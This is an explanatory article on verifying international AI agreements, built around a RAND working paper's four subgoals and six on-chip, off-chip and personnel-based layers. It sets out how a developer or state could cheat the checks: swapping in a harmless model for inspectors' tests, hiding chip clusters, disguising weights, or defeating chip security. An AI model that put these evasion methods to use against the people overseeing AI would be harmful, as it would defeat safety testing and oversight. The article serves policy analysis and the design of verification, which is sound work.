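# On-chip, off-chip and personnel-based verification of AI agreements, and the case for using them together

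## What a verifier of an AI agreement has to establish

Verifying an AI agreement means checking that a state or company is keeping its promise to limit its AI. The agreement could cap how many specialised chips a country owns, ban certain training data, or require powerful models to be tested before release. Punishing a breach is a separate step, called enforcement. States also separate the two in nuclear diplomacy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to governments, mostly through the UN Security Council.

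The leading AI powers have no agreement of this kind. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on very advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but they included no means of verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the same two countries would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Verification is central to their draft because the parties do not trust each other.

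### Why rivals want to check, and why checking is hard

A government that restrains its own AI industry weakens that industry, and if its rival carries on, it still faces the dangers of the rival's systems. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) concludes that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. When an interviewer asked US Vice President Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*).

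So whether anyone can check a limit may decide whether anyone signs it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), takes the same view. Even so, a government that expects to win the AI race may refuse limits however well others could check them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) with both Chinese and Western authors, makes the more modest claim that verification could widen the scope for cooperation.

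An outsider can learn little about what an AI developer is doing. Developers closely guard their models' weights, the billions of numbers set during training that form the core of a model. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but this reveals nothing about a model that the developer uses only in-house, or one that a government runs for cyberattacks or disinformation. A dishonest developer might also recognise an inspector's questions by their wording or the internet address they come from, and send them to a better-behaved model. Even if a model behaves well when tested, that doesn't show how it was made.

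Inspectors can look for data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power supplies, but finding them is not enough. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Scher and Thiergart, so a developer could switch a data centre from a permitted job to a forbidden one without moving any machines. Cankaya and colleagues compare AI verification unfavourably with nuclear arms control, because computing power has far more innocent uses than fissile material. An article in Lawfare places AI among the harder verification problems because of scale, technical complexity and geopolitics, but still considers verification possible.

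### What the RAND paper rests on

In a working paper that RAND, an American policy research institute, posted in July 2025, Baker, Kulp, Marks, Brundage and Heim try to spell out in unusual detail what verification must achieve. They argue that states could eventually verify compliance in six largely independent ways, which fall into three groups: features in the chips, devices that monitor the chips, and people who know what the chips are doing.

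The RAND paper draws on a review of the literature on AI, computer security and arms control, and on 18 semi-structured interviews with experts, some of whom the researchers found through their own professional networks. The researchers had no full verification system to study, so they looked for ways to defeat each method on paper and fixed the weaknesses where they could. The paper's verdicts on which methods would work are therefore informed judgement and deserve less confidence than test results. It also had not gone through formal peer review when RAND posted it. The way it divides up the problem rests on logic and doesn't need experimental support.

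Other researchers have adopted the division. Cankaya and colleagues reprint it in a paper for a large machine-learning conference in 2026, citing the 2025 text rather than a later edition. They count that text among three major works in the field, with the Oxford report and the paper by Scher and Thiergart. The three works are not fully independent, because Brundage and Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report.

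### Prover, Verifier and declaration

The RAND paper takes the terms Prover and Verifier from computer security. The Prover is the state or company that has to show it is complying, and the Verifier is the state or body that checks the Prover's claims. Under a treaty, the Prover would usually be a government, which would then have to make its own companies comply. The Verifier could be an international agency modeled on the IAEA, or the other party to the treaty, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear forces.

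Each round begins with a declaration, the Prover's confidential report of what AI chips it owns and what it ran on them. The report of what it ran includes model weights, training code, training data, records of what users typed and what the models produced, and supporting figures such as how busy the chips were. The Prover might file every few months or every few days; checking more often catches a breach sooner, but the cost rises roughly in proportion. The Verifier then has to find out whether the declaration is true, whether the work in it obeys the rules, and whether anything is missing.

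### Four ways to cheat

Suppose a rule requires a frontier model (one built with computing power on the largest scale) to pass a test for weapons risk before wide release. Testers would have to find, for example, that it gives no serious help with making a biological weapon. A developer whose model would fail might still want to release it widely, whether to the public, a whole army, or thousands of business customers under contract.

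The developer either puts this release in its declaration or leaves it out.

If the developer declares the release, it can lie about it. It can report that its customers are using an older, less dangerous model and hand that model over for testing. The old model passes while the servers run the dangerous one. To catch this, the Verifier has to establish *accuracy*, meaning that the developer's work matches its declaration. Here, the Verifier has to show that the answers customers receive come from the declared model. Training runs need the same check, and so do chips that the developer claims to use for something other than AI.

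The developer could also declare the dangerous model truthfully, with its real weights, and hope nobody notices that it never passed the weapons test. An accuracy check would find nothing wrong, because nothing in the declaration is false. The Verifier therefore also has to establish *compliance*, meaning that the declared work obeys the rules. In this example, it does so by running the weapons test on the declared weights. A different rule would need a different test, though the machinery for running it could stay the same.

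If the developer does not declare the release, it still needs chips to run the model. It could use chips the Verifier already knows about, for example by reporting a tenth of the machines in a declared data centre as idle while they serve the dangerous model. To guard against this, the Verifier needs *full accounting*, meaning assurance that known data centres do no large-scale undeclared work.

The remaining option is to use chips that the Verifier does not know about. These could be in a warehouse abroad, in a locked room at a declared site, or in small lots at many addresses. The Verifier therefore has to establish that there are *no hidden clusters*, meaning no large undeclared stock of chips under one owner's control.

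Together, these four subgoals are enough to rule out a large violation. If the declarations are accurate and compliant, the known chips do nothing undeclared, and there are no unknown chips in large numbers, then the dangerous model is not in wide use. In practice the Verifier will reach some degree of confidence on each subgoal, and might accept 90 per cent. The RAND scheme grew out of the IAEA's practice of asking whether a declaration is correct and complete. It renames correctness as accuracy, splits completeness in two, and adds compliance, since an accurate declaration can still describe a breach.

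Some rules require a Verifier to establish less. To enforce a cap on chip ownership, it only has to know what chips the Prover says it owns and look for hidden clusters. It doesn't need to know what the chips are doing. To enforce a rule that a company must run the model it advertises, the Verifier only has to establish accuracy.

### Why count chips

The last two subgoals concern where computing power is and what it does. The RAND paper compares computing power with other ingredients of AI on two criteria: how far an ingredient has uses outside large-scale AI, and how much physical space it takes up. Electricity is hard to hide in bulk, but everyone uses it, and tracing a power station's output to all its users would be difficult. Algorithms for the largest models are fairly specialised, but they fit on a small drive, and training data is just as easy to carry. Water has many other uses,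 and some data centres hardly need it for cooling. AI researchers are somewhat specialised but can do plenty of other work. High-end AI chips do well on both criteria, so a Verifier can account for them with less intrusion into unrelated activities.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's scientific advisers, adds that frontier developers cannot do without computing power, and that the amount they use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres train no AI and the chip supply chain runs through a few bottlenecks. Tracking data centres would also encourage a party that wanted to cheat to split one training run across many small sites. The RAND definition accounts for this by treating scattered chips under one owner as a single cluster.

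MIRI calls computing power a useful but imperfect measure of danger. Chips show the Verifier where to look, but the Verifier in the example still needs the weapons test to judge whether the model is safe to release, and that test could be poor. Writing good rules and tests is a separate, unsolved problem.

### Why only large-scale compute, and what that leaves out

The six layers in the RAND paper are designed to cover large-scale compute, meaning the work of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. The paper uses "thousands" to avoid suggesting that an exact number has special meaning, and negotiators might set the threshold at hundreds of thousands.

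Setting it much lower would quickly cause problems. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 H100s, the AI chips Nvidia sold at the same time. A Verifier who wanted to know what every few dozen AI chips were doing would therefore have to make sure nobody anywhere was secretly assembling a hundred gaming cards. Many checks also rely on samples and estimates, which are too imprecise to detect small violations.

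The threshold leaves a gap, because a developer can train a small, specialised model well below it, and a small group could run a few copies of a frontier model there too. The RAND paper concedes that a frontier model may not need wide use to be dangerous. In the running example, a Verifier could be confident that no untested model had been released to millions of people and still miss the copy that helped one laboratory build a weapon.

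The line also moves, because work that once took thousands of chips will take hundreds as chips improve and algorithms need fewer of them. The authors accept that verification cannot hold back a given capability for ever, and see it as a way to watch the newest systems while others prepare defences.

Limits on research are even harder to verify by counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats them as a separate problem and lists 28 possible mechanisms. Counting chips also largely misses AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to any detailed checks.

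### Why the checks must protect secrets

The declaration contains almost everything a rival would want to steal. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, the training code reveals years of research, and the usage records may hold medical data or classified material. Yet the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that checking AI rules may require access to the detailed content of computations, including data and code. The Verifier also has to keep the weapons test secret, because a developer who could read it in advance could prepare the model to pass it.

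The solution is to let a lot of information into the check and very little out. A pass or fail result is one bit, while the weights of a large model may fill terabytes, so a Prover who controls the size of the answer can be fairly sure that it doesn't contain the model. Even a few kilobytes are riskier, because they could contain an algorithm. But one bit gives the Verifier little information when a result is ambiguous, and any extra detail that would resolve the ambiguity could also leak secrets. Several on-chip and off-chip methods are designed to manage this tradeoff.

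The list of chips a Prover owns is less sensitive. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### The weakest subgoal

A RAND rule of thumb holds that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. Suppose a Verifier would catch 95 per cent of false declarations, of honestly declared but forbidden work, and of secret jobs on known chips, but only one in three hidden data centres. A developer set on releasing the dangerous model will build a hidden data centre if it can afford one. The regime would catch only a third of the developers that do so, and further spending on the other three subgoals would not raise that figure.

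Secret data centres are expensive, so a Prover short of money may choose a cheaper way to violate the agreement, even if it carries a greater risk of being caught.

Small violations that add up to a large one are the more awkward exception. Suppose the agreement treats 4,000 chips as large-scale, and a developer runs undeclared work on 2,500 chips in its known data centres and another 2,500 in a secret one. Each operation is below the threshold, but together they are a large-scale violation. The Verifier may be more or less likely to catch this combination than a single large violation. The RAND paper suggests a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each subgoal, so that each 2,500-chip operation would count as a violation. This closes the gap in principle, but the Verifier then has to detect smaller violations, for which sampling and estimates work least well.

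## How the three families are defined and where their borders lie

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), identifies more than 20 mechanisms for checking on a Prover, each a method or technology that helps with at least one of the four subgoals. For example, inspectors might examine a sample of AI chips to confirm that nobody has moved them to an undeclared data centre. This helps rule out hidden clusters, but it doesn't show what the chips were computing.

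A layer is a set of mechanisms that rest on similar assumptions, have similar costs, and include one for each subgoal. A Verifier with a single complete layer could therefore check an agreement from end to end. If the assumption behind a layer is false, the whole layer may fail, but a layer with a different assumption should still work. Three complete layers give the Verifier three chances to catch the same violation.

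A layer can have fewer than four parts, because some mechanisms serve several subgoals. An employee could report any of the four kinds of cheating, so a whistleblower programme is a complete layer by itself. The on-chip layer has two parts. Signed records from the chips cover accuracy, compliance and full accounting. Chips that block forbidden work address the problem of hidden clusters, because a secret stock of such chips would be useless for a violation.

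In practice the layers are not fully separate. Before a Verifier can rely on chips that refuse forbidden work, it has to find the factories that make AI chips, and perhaps older clusters too. Baker and colleagues expect it to do this with satellite images and other less technical methods, so they count the on-chip layer as only partly independent on this subgoal. They also describe only one off-chip method for checking compliance, running the tests on separate, secured computers, so both off-chip layers have to use it.

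The researchers judged which mechanisms could plausibly work, then divided them into six layers that overlapped as little as possible. The number of layers therefore depends on those judgments, so someone who thought interviews could not work against a determined state would count five.

### The six layers and what they rely on

A family is a looser grouping of layers that get their information from the same kind of source. The table follows the summary by Baker and colleagues.

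| Family | Layer | What the Verifier receives | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip | Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the chips' work, for confidential analysis | The fullest view of what the chips do | Severe security problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Off-chip | Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange, to compare with the declaration | Could work with existing chips; designers can put security first | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
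| Off-chip | Analog sensors | Readings such as power draw, and the results of re-running declared work | Could work with existing chips; designers can put security first | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Personnel-based | Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Fairly simple, with precedents, and nearly ready to use | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
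| Personnel-based | Interviews | Answers from staff, and contradictions between them | Fairly simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie well |
| Personnel-based | National intelligence | Findings from human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | May work without the Prover's cooperation | More hostile, and hard for third parties to check |

On-chip verification relies on records made by the chip being monitored. The manufacturer builds in features such as secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with approved system software, and that software keeps the records. The records are made where the code and data are, so the Verifier doesn't have to guess. But if someone has sabotaged the chip, the Verifier can't trust its records.

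In off-chip verification, the Verifier attaches separate equipment and infers what the AI chip is doing from its traffic or power use, so the Verifier does not have to trust the chip. A small undeclared job can go undetected within the margin of error. The Prover also has to be sure that the equipment is not a spying device, so both sides would want to agree on a simple design and take apart a sample of the devices.

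Personnel-based verification relies on the difficulty of keeping a large group silent. Large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people, so a violator has to either hide the violation from most of them or trust them all to keep it secret. AI that automates their work could make this easier.

The off-chip family is the least clearly defined of the three. Harack and colleagues define it as verification hardware placed anywhere except on the AI chip. Baker and colleagues define it more broadly, as methods that depend neither on features in the chip nor on leaks or disclosures from staff. The family therefore includes any method that doesn't fit the other two, including several that are hard to classify.

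### Cases near the borders

Since a layer groups mechanisms by their assumptions, a good way to place a doubtful case is to ask what would make it fail.

**A locked server enclosure.** Engineers could seal a server full of AI chips in a tamper-proof case that blocks work unless it complies with the rules. Equipment outside the AI chips decides whether the work is allowed, so a hidden flaw in the chips need not defeat the lock, whereas a flaw in the case would. Baker and colleagues therefore call the enclosure off-chip, even though it contains the AI chips and does the same job as a chip that refuses forbidden work.

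In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) classify a closely related device, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), as an on-chip mechanism. They do so because they are contrasting technology that can govern chips remotely with inspectors who have to visit. One version of FlexHEG consists of a secure processor beside the AI chip, with an enclosure around both that destroys the AI chip if anyone interferes. For a Verifier worried about sabotage, the off-chip label is more informative. The added processor can be much slower and simpler than the AI chip, which makes it easier to secure, and engineers can fit it to existing chips.

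The Verifier **tracks chips from factory to destruction** by checking the location and owner of a random sample. Inspectors do most of the checking, perhaps with video cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. Baker and colleagues admit that this is only loosely off-chip, but point out that the cameras are separate devices and that the other two families fit less well.

Whether a chip registry belongs in the on-chip family depends partly on how the Verifier identifies each chip. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter, whose random pattern an inspector can photograph and compare later. This needs no help from the chip. A registry could instead ask each chip to prove its identity over the internet with a secret key stored inside it. This version does the same job, but it belongs in the on-chip family because it depends on the chip's own security. A Prover who extracted the key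 could make another machine impersonate the chip.

A Verifier can take a random segment of a declared training run, repeat it on a trusted cluster and see whether the results roughly match. This check belongs to the analog sensor layer even though it uses no meter or tap, because the layer's off-chip devices include computers for analysing data as well as instruments for collecting it. The layer also needs a way to check whether the declaration is accurate. A power meter can suggest how much work the chips did, but re-running is needed to test whether it was the declared work. This classification is less clear if the trusted cluster uses the same model of chip as the Prover, because a flaw hidden in that model could also affect the check.

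Cyber espionage falls under personnel-based verification, even though the hackers may never speak to an employee, because Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as one mechanism that includes human sources, intercepted signals and hacking. This placement makes sense when hackers steal messages in which staff discuss a violation, since the violator has still failed to keep a group's secret, but much less sense when they copy records straight from a server. Harack and colleagues avoid the problem by classing intelligence operations separately, with satellite images, as unilateral methods. They also doubt that spying could provide reliable, continuing access to the details of everything a rival's data centres compute. If that is right, intelligence would be unlikely to cover accuracy and full accounting, and so would not qualify as a layer.

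In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI laboratories. Although evaluators are people, this method isn't personnel-based in the RAND sense, because the personnel family depends on the Prover's own people revealing information. An outside evaluator has no secret to keep for the Prover, so the method doesn't require anyone to speak without permission.

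It is better to classify each thing the evaluator does separately. Baker and colleagues say that human auditors, fixed software or AI agents can carry out the technical tests in the on-chip and off-chip layers, so an evaluator who runs a weapons test on a model is helping to check compliance within those layers. If the same evaluator questions engineers about what they have built, that is an interview. An engineer who approaches the evaluator in private is a whistleblower, and whistleblowing should work better when staff regularly meet the Verifier's people in person. Harack and colleagues instead count inspectors and "assessors", who judge compliance from the information they are given, as part of personnel-centred verification.

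On either scheme, embedded evaluators do not make a complete layer. An evaluator can test the model the developer provides, but needs other evidence to know that customers receive answers from that model, or that the developer has no data centre elsewhere. Evaluators could also leak secrets, because the Prover cannot wipe a person's memory after a test as it can a computer's. It could limit how much of the intermediate results the evaluator sees or, in the extreme, physically isolate volunteers. Harack and colleagues question whether people would notice much in a huge training dataset that their software had missed, though they expect human judgement to help with smaller objects, such as a plan for how a developer will run a model.

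### Supplements, and why they still matter

Baker and colleagues class 15 further mechanisms as supplements, outside the layers. A supplement either cannot complete any subgoal or is one that a Prover could clearly evade even if the Verifier used it well. The mechanisms within the layers at least have a plausible defence, in theory, against every trick the researchers identified.

A Prover can hide a data centre from satellite images by building it underground or underwater, or by making it look like another kind of facility. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more hopeful about infrared images because computing equipment gives off a lot of heat, but they note that a Prover could pump the heat into a large body of water. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for data centres might work if the Verifier cared only about those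 with more than 50,000 AI chips, though even then they would rather track the chips.

Inspectors looking for undeclared clusters also need to know where to look first. When they visit declared data centres, the Prover has already supplied the address, so they only have to count what is there. Scher and Thiergart describe visits to declared sites as one of their two main approaches to locating chips, and the only one technically feasible today.

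Cameras at a data centre can reveal that someone has opened a server or carried chips away, but not what the chips are computing. Financial auditors can check whether an organisation's cash flows add up, but a Prover can forge documents or buy through shell companies.

Coarse workload classification uses measurements such as power draw to tell whether chips are training a model or running one. That isn't enough to enforce a rule against releasing an untested model, because the Verifier has to know which model the chips are running. Training may also increasingly involve running finished models to generate training data. But if an agreement limited only training and not the use of finished models, classification could do much more of the verification. It is therefore a supplement because of the broad rules that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

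A supplement that fails can still help a stronger method succeed. Suppose a state builds a data centre on the seabed to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience of this, so the state may have to hire one of them, and its employees could become whistleblowers or sources for a foreign intelligence service. An underground site would need more common skills, but Baker and colleagues expect it would still cost more and involve more accomplices than building in the open. Forging accounts also involves people who know the accounts are false.

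This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much the extra exposure helps. It is weakest against a state that already has a loyal construction force used to secret work, because the supplement would make cheating harder without adding many people who might talk.

### Other ways of dividing the field

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by the access they require. A government can use satellites, customs records and financial intelligence on its own, whereas inspecting a data centre or chip factory requires the other state's permission. Automatic reports from chips require rules that bind the hardware makers. This classification shows better than RAND's what a state could try before any treaty exists.

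The division used by Wasil and colleagues also splits the personnel family. A government can encourage whistleblowers in a rival state without asking, but it needs permission to interview the rival's engineers. The split is not entirely clean, because a determined state could block its employees from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person contact as a remedy, an idea they credit to Baker, but this also depends on access. Their division is also a poor guide to whether a set of methods is complete, because it covers only unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training. It leaves out a developer who secretly releases an untested model using permitted chips.

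Scher and Thiergart organise methods by policy goal, such as locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and showing that a test result belongs to the model it is attributed to. This would be the most convenient arrangement for negotiators who had already chosen one of these goals. It also makes substitutes easy to see, because it lists inspectors and cameras alongside the tracking technology they could replace until it is ready. Shared weaknesses are harder to spot. Chips that report their own location and chips that certify a test result appear under separate goals, although an attacker who could defeat the chips' security might defeat both. The RAND division puts them in the same layer.

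Harack and colleagues use the categories closest to the RAND families, dividing methods into on-chip, off-chip, personnel-centred and unilateral. They pay more attention to politics when comparing the two hardware groups. The makers of advanced AI chips guard their designs, and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. Off-chip equipment can usually be slower and simpler, so rival states could build it together or test it afterwards. Harack and colleagues also separate new on-chip features, which would take years to spread, from confidential computing, which some leading chips already have. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing the data to each other. Baker and colleagues place both kinds of on-chip method in one layer and doubt that the existing versions are secure enough.

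The two groups disagree more seriously about personnel-based methods. Harack and colleagues consider these methods useful alongside others but less suited to supporting an agreement alone, because a Prover can employ only loyal staff or keep witnesses away from the Verifier. Since a layer must, by definition, be able to support an agreement alone, the three personnel-based layers would be closer to strong supplements on their view.

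## On-chip verification: chips that report on their own use

The on-chip layer depends on two security features, secure boot and Confidential Computing. Versions of both are already common because they help protect computer owners from hackers. A Verifier facing a hostile state would need much stronger versions.

### Secure boot

Secure boot limits a chip to approved system software, the firmware and operating system that control everything else the chip does. When the chip starts, a small built-in program checks the digital signature on the next piece of software. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. If the signature is invalid, the chip does not run the software.

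The chip also stores its own private key. The approved software signs its records with this key, so the Verifier can distinguish them from records the Prover invented later. The key also allows *remote attestation*, in which the chip signs a short fingerprint of its software and the Verifier compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version.

Baker and colleagues treat secure boot as the layer's only essential feature. It must be at least tamper-evident, and unless it is also tamper-proof, inspectors would have to check random chips for signs of interference. Switching secure boot off counts as interference, but many chips let their owners do so, and vendors who tried to remove that option have left flaws that attackers could exploit. A Verifier could instead have each chip count how long it has run without approved software. Harack and colleagues describe another safeguard, in which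 the Verifier sends each chip a coded question every few seconds, so the Prover has little time to alter anything between answers. That may not suit data centres kept offline for security.

The parties also have to agree on who approves the software, which is currently usually the company that sells the chip. A Chinese Verifier is unlikely to trust what Nvidia says about American data centres, so the parties would have to revoke the company's key and give the Verifier that authority. Baker and colleagues think this may be feasible, since revoking keys is a routine function of cryptographic systems.

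### Confidential Computing

The Verifier in the running example has a secret weapons test, and the developer has secret model weights. Confidential Computing is meant to let them run the test on the model without revealing the test or the weights. Both sides first read the code of the program that will run the test. They then encrypt their data and give access only to that program, running on particular hardware. While the program runs, the hardware keeps everyone out, including the owner of the machine. At the end, the hardware signs the result, which shows that the agreed program produced it. The program can also limit what the test may do, for example by letting it query the model but not read individual weights.

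The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. They used existing versions of Confidential Computing to run confidential safety evaluations. The pilot is evidence that the arrangement can run, but weaker evidence that it would survive an attack by the machine's owner, because the partners were cooperating.

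Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations of AI chips offer Confidential Computing, and Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced their own versions. Nvidia advertised Blackwell as able to run it across large clusters at close to normal speed, which matters because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips at once. But Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia did not intend the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a business renting computers, but a Verifier has to worry about a government that controls the building and can take the chips apart.

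### How a chip certifies its work

With these features, the Prover's chips can issue *workload certificates*, signed records of how they produced their results. A limited version is available as open-source software, and Baker and colleagues sketch a fuller one. Suppose the developer with the dangerous model loads a job onto a cluster that uses the fuller version.

The developer first has to label the job. These labels, its declaration, show whether the chips will train a model or run one, and which parts of memory or packets of data will hold the weights, the training data and the users' messages. The developer doesn't have to describe the code, because it has to load the code anyway.

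The system software then checks the labels for *accuracy* by comparing them with the code and with the data moving through the cluster. A developer might label its old, harmless model as the one answering customers while keeping the dangerous weights in memory under another name. The software therefore looks for the patterns that real weights produce. During training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine figures for the whole set of weights, and the weights are the cluster's main output at the end. Inspecting only what enters and leaves the cluster is not enough, because a developer could disguise forbidden weights as innocent output, and a cluster can generate its own training data.

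Nobody has fully solved this step. Developers write their own code and can arrange weights and data to confuse the software. Baker and colleagues list recognizing disguised weights and data among the main research problems for the layer.

Once the software has found the real weights, it can run the weapons test on them, or confirm that the developer's code ran it properly. This step serves *compliance*. If the Verifier wants to keep the test questions secret, it can run the test through Confidential Computing, or have the chip sign a log and run the test later on a trusted cluster.

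The chip then signs a certificate that links the result to particular weights, code and data. Once a model is in use, the chip can also certify that a given answer came from that model and a given prompt.

The developer could still throw away incriminating certificates, so the last step is meant to ensure *full accounting*. The chip can store a count of certificates that only goes up, perhaps by burning tiny fuses. If the count is 500 and the developer hands over 480 certificates, 20 are missing. The Verifier includes a new random number with each request for the count, so the developer cannot reuse an old answer.

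The Verifier could also add up the computing time on the certificates. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours, so if the certificates cover only 6.48 million, a tenth of the chip-hours are unaccounted for. But the Verifier has to know how many chips there are, and the method only works against a developer that claims they ran almost continuously. The developer in the earlier example says a tenth of its machines were idle, which would explain the gap, so the Verifier would still need the count. A developer might also run its chips faster than their rated speed to fit extra work into each hour.

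The developer could also build a cluster in which some chips follow the protocol and others keep no records, then use the second group to pass data or instructions secretly. To prevent this, chips could connect only to neighbours that present a certificate signed by the Verifier. Alternatively, the processor in charge could list every chip in the cluster on each certificate, which would reveal any additions or omissions.

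Certificates can't rule out hidden clusters, though. A chip in a secret data centre could keep perfect records that nobody ever collects.

### Chips that stop without a licence

Compliance-locked chips are meant to fill that gap. The simplest version uses *offline licensing*, where a licence is a signed permission to run at full speed for a limited time. The chip produces its certificates, and the Verifier checks them before issuing the next licence. If no licence arrives, the chip slows down until it is of little use. The owner of a secret data centre could not ask for licences without revealing that it exists. In a more ambitious version, the chip would check the work automatically, so nobody would have to issue licences.

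"Offline" means the chip needs no steady connection to the issuer, so a secure site can stay off the internet. Intel has already used licensing in some of its processors. To stop an owner from collecting licences in advance, the issuer can require the chip to use its private key to respond to a new cryptographic challenge at every renewal. A late request might prompt an inspection, but Harack and colleagues warn that AI chips often break down, so a chip that stops responding is poor evidence of cheating. Licensing also cannot restrict chips made without the lock.

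A Verifier who can withhold a chip's licence can also switch the chip off, so the same device handles both verification and enforcement, which a treaty would normally keep separate. The chips then stop before a violation gets far. But whoever issues the licences could also shut down a rival's computers in an unrelated trade dispute, and a thief who stole the signing key could shut them down too.

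Nvidia has used the second danger to argue against remote shutdown altogether. Its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", the company said in August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), because these would give hackers a way in. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose them, as foreign customers may not want to buy chips that the US government can turn off. But its technical point applies to any remotely operated lock, including one required by a treaty.

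Baker and colleagues point to proposals that would require several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that neither the United States nor China could order a shutdown alone. Refusing to renew a licence would also need joint approval, because the issuer could otherwise stop the chips by letting the licence expire. However, if the Prover is one of the parties that must approve, it can veto its own punishment, which makes the lock much less effective.

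A milder arrangement lets the Verifier see the licences but not control them. The Prover issues its own licences from a small set of known chips, and the Verifier monitors all data going in and out of them. A secret data centre would still have to request licences from these chips, and the Verifier would see the request. The Verifier could not stop anyone's work, but a saboteur could do so by destroying the issuing chips, so the Prover would want to keep spares in very secure places. The same choice between watching and blocking arises with locked server enclosures.

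### Why read the chip at all

These designs are complicated, but Baker and colleagues think on-chip verification could eventually leave the smallest margins of error of any layer, because its records come directly from the code and data. This advantage should grow as algorithms improve, since a dangerous job that needs fewer chips is easier to miss in an estimate made from outside.

All of this assumes that the chip is working as the Verifier believes, and there are good reasons for doubt.

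### The security record

In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Researchers have found many flaws in Intel's 2015 version of Confidential Computing, and Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had secure boot failures. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related technologies. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained.

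The number of known flaws depends partly on how hard people have looked for them, and some products have become more secure. In the early 2010s, iPhone owners often bypassed secure boot to install software that Apple had not approved. By 2024, the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had not been updated for several years, though an intelligence service would not publish the methods it found.

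AI chips have not had the scrutiny that might lead to similar progress. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024. When the RAND paper appeared, Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies that did have one rarely offered more than $100,000, even for the most serious flaws, and a state that wanted to cheat on a treaty could easily pay more.

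Chip companies put speed ahead of security because customers pay for speed, while security features can slow a chip down and fixing a flaw can delay its launch. One expert found it "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to sacrifice performance. The conflict is sharpest in on-chip verification because the same chip has to do the AI work quickly and keep trustworthy records of it.

### When the maker is on the other side

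Security research usually assumes that a chip was designed honestly and that someone else is attacking it. In an agreement between the United States and China, the Verifier may not trust the chip's designer. A Chinese inspector would have to rely on records from American-designed chips, and an American inspector on records from Huawei's.

A dishonest designer could build a hidden way to bypass the record-keeping into the chip's circuits. It could also understate the chip's speed, so that each certified chip-hour left room for undeclared work. The designer usually holds the key that approves firmware updates, so it could approve malicious firmware, which might even report a false fingerprint of itself. The factory could alter the chip without the designer's knowledge. After delivery, the Prover controls the building and can attack the chip physically, although tamper-evident cameras would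 make that harder to conceal.

Some of these flaws would be permanent. Engineers can update much of a chip's software, but part of the start-up code is often stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, and no update can change the circuits. Removing a flaw in that code or in the circuits means replacing the chip.

Baker and colleagues use one year of sales to illustrate the cost of replacing chips. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023. At $30,000 each, about the price of an H100, replacing them would cost about $120 billion.

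The number of chips is now larger. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the world was entering the range of millions to tens of millions of AI data centre chips in use at once. At the same price, replacing 10 million would cost $300 billion, and replacing 20 million $600 billion. These rough figures leave out installation, lost working time and changes in price. They may also overstate the extra cost of a treaty, because owners buy new AI chips every few years anyway. If secure designs were introduced as old chips wore out, owners would already have planned to spend most of the money. But that would take years, and the Verifier would need another layer in the meantime.

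### Can rivals learn to trust a chip?

Baker and colleagues think the hardware problems may be solvable with enough effort. The designer would disclose the design, the Verifier would confirm that real chips match it, and experts from both sides would search the design for weaknesses.

**Open designs** already exist for some of the components that hold a chip's keys. Publishing a whole design would be harder because it would expose the makers' trade secrets. Baker and colleagues reply that thieves have reportedly already taken many of the secrets of leading AI chips, so disclosure might do less harm than it seems. The chip also has to match the published design. A dishonest maker could include the open security component as a decoy, unconnected to the parts that matter.

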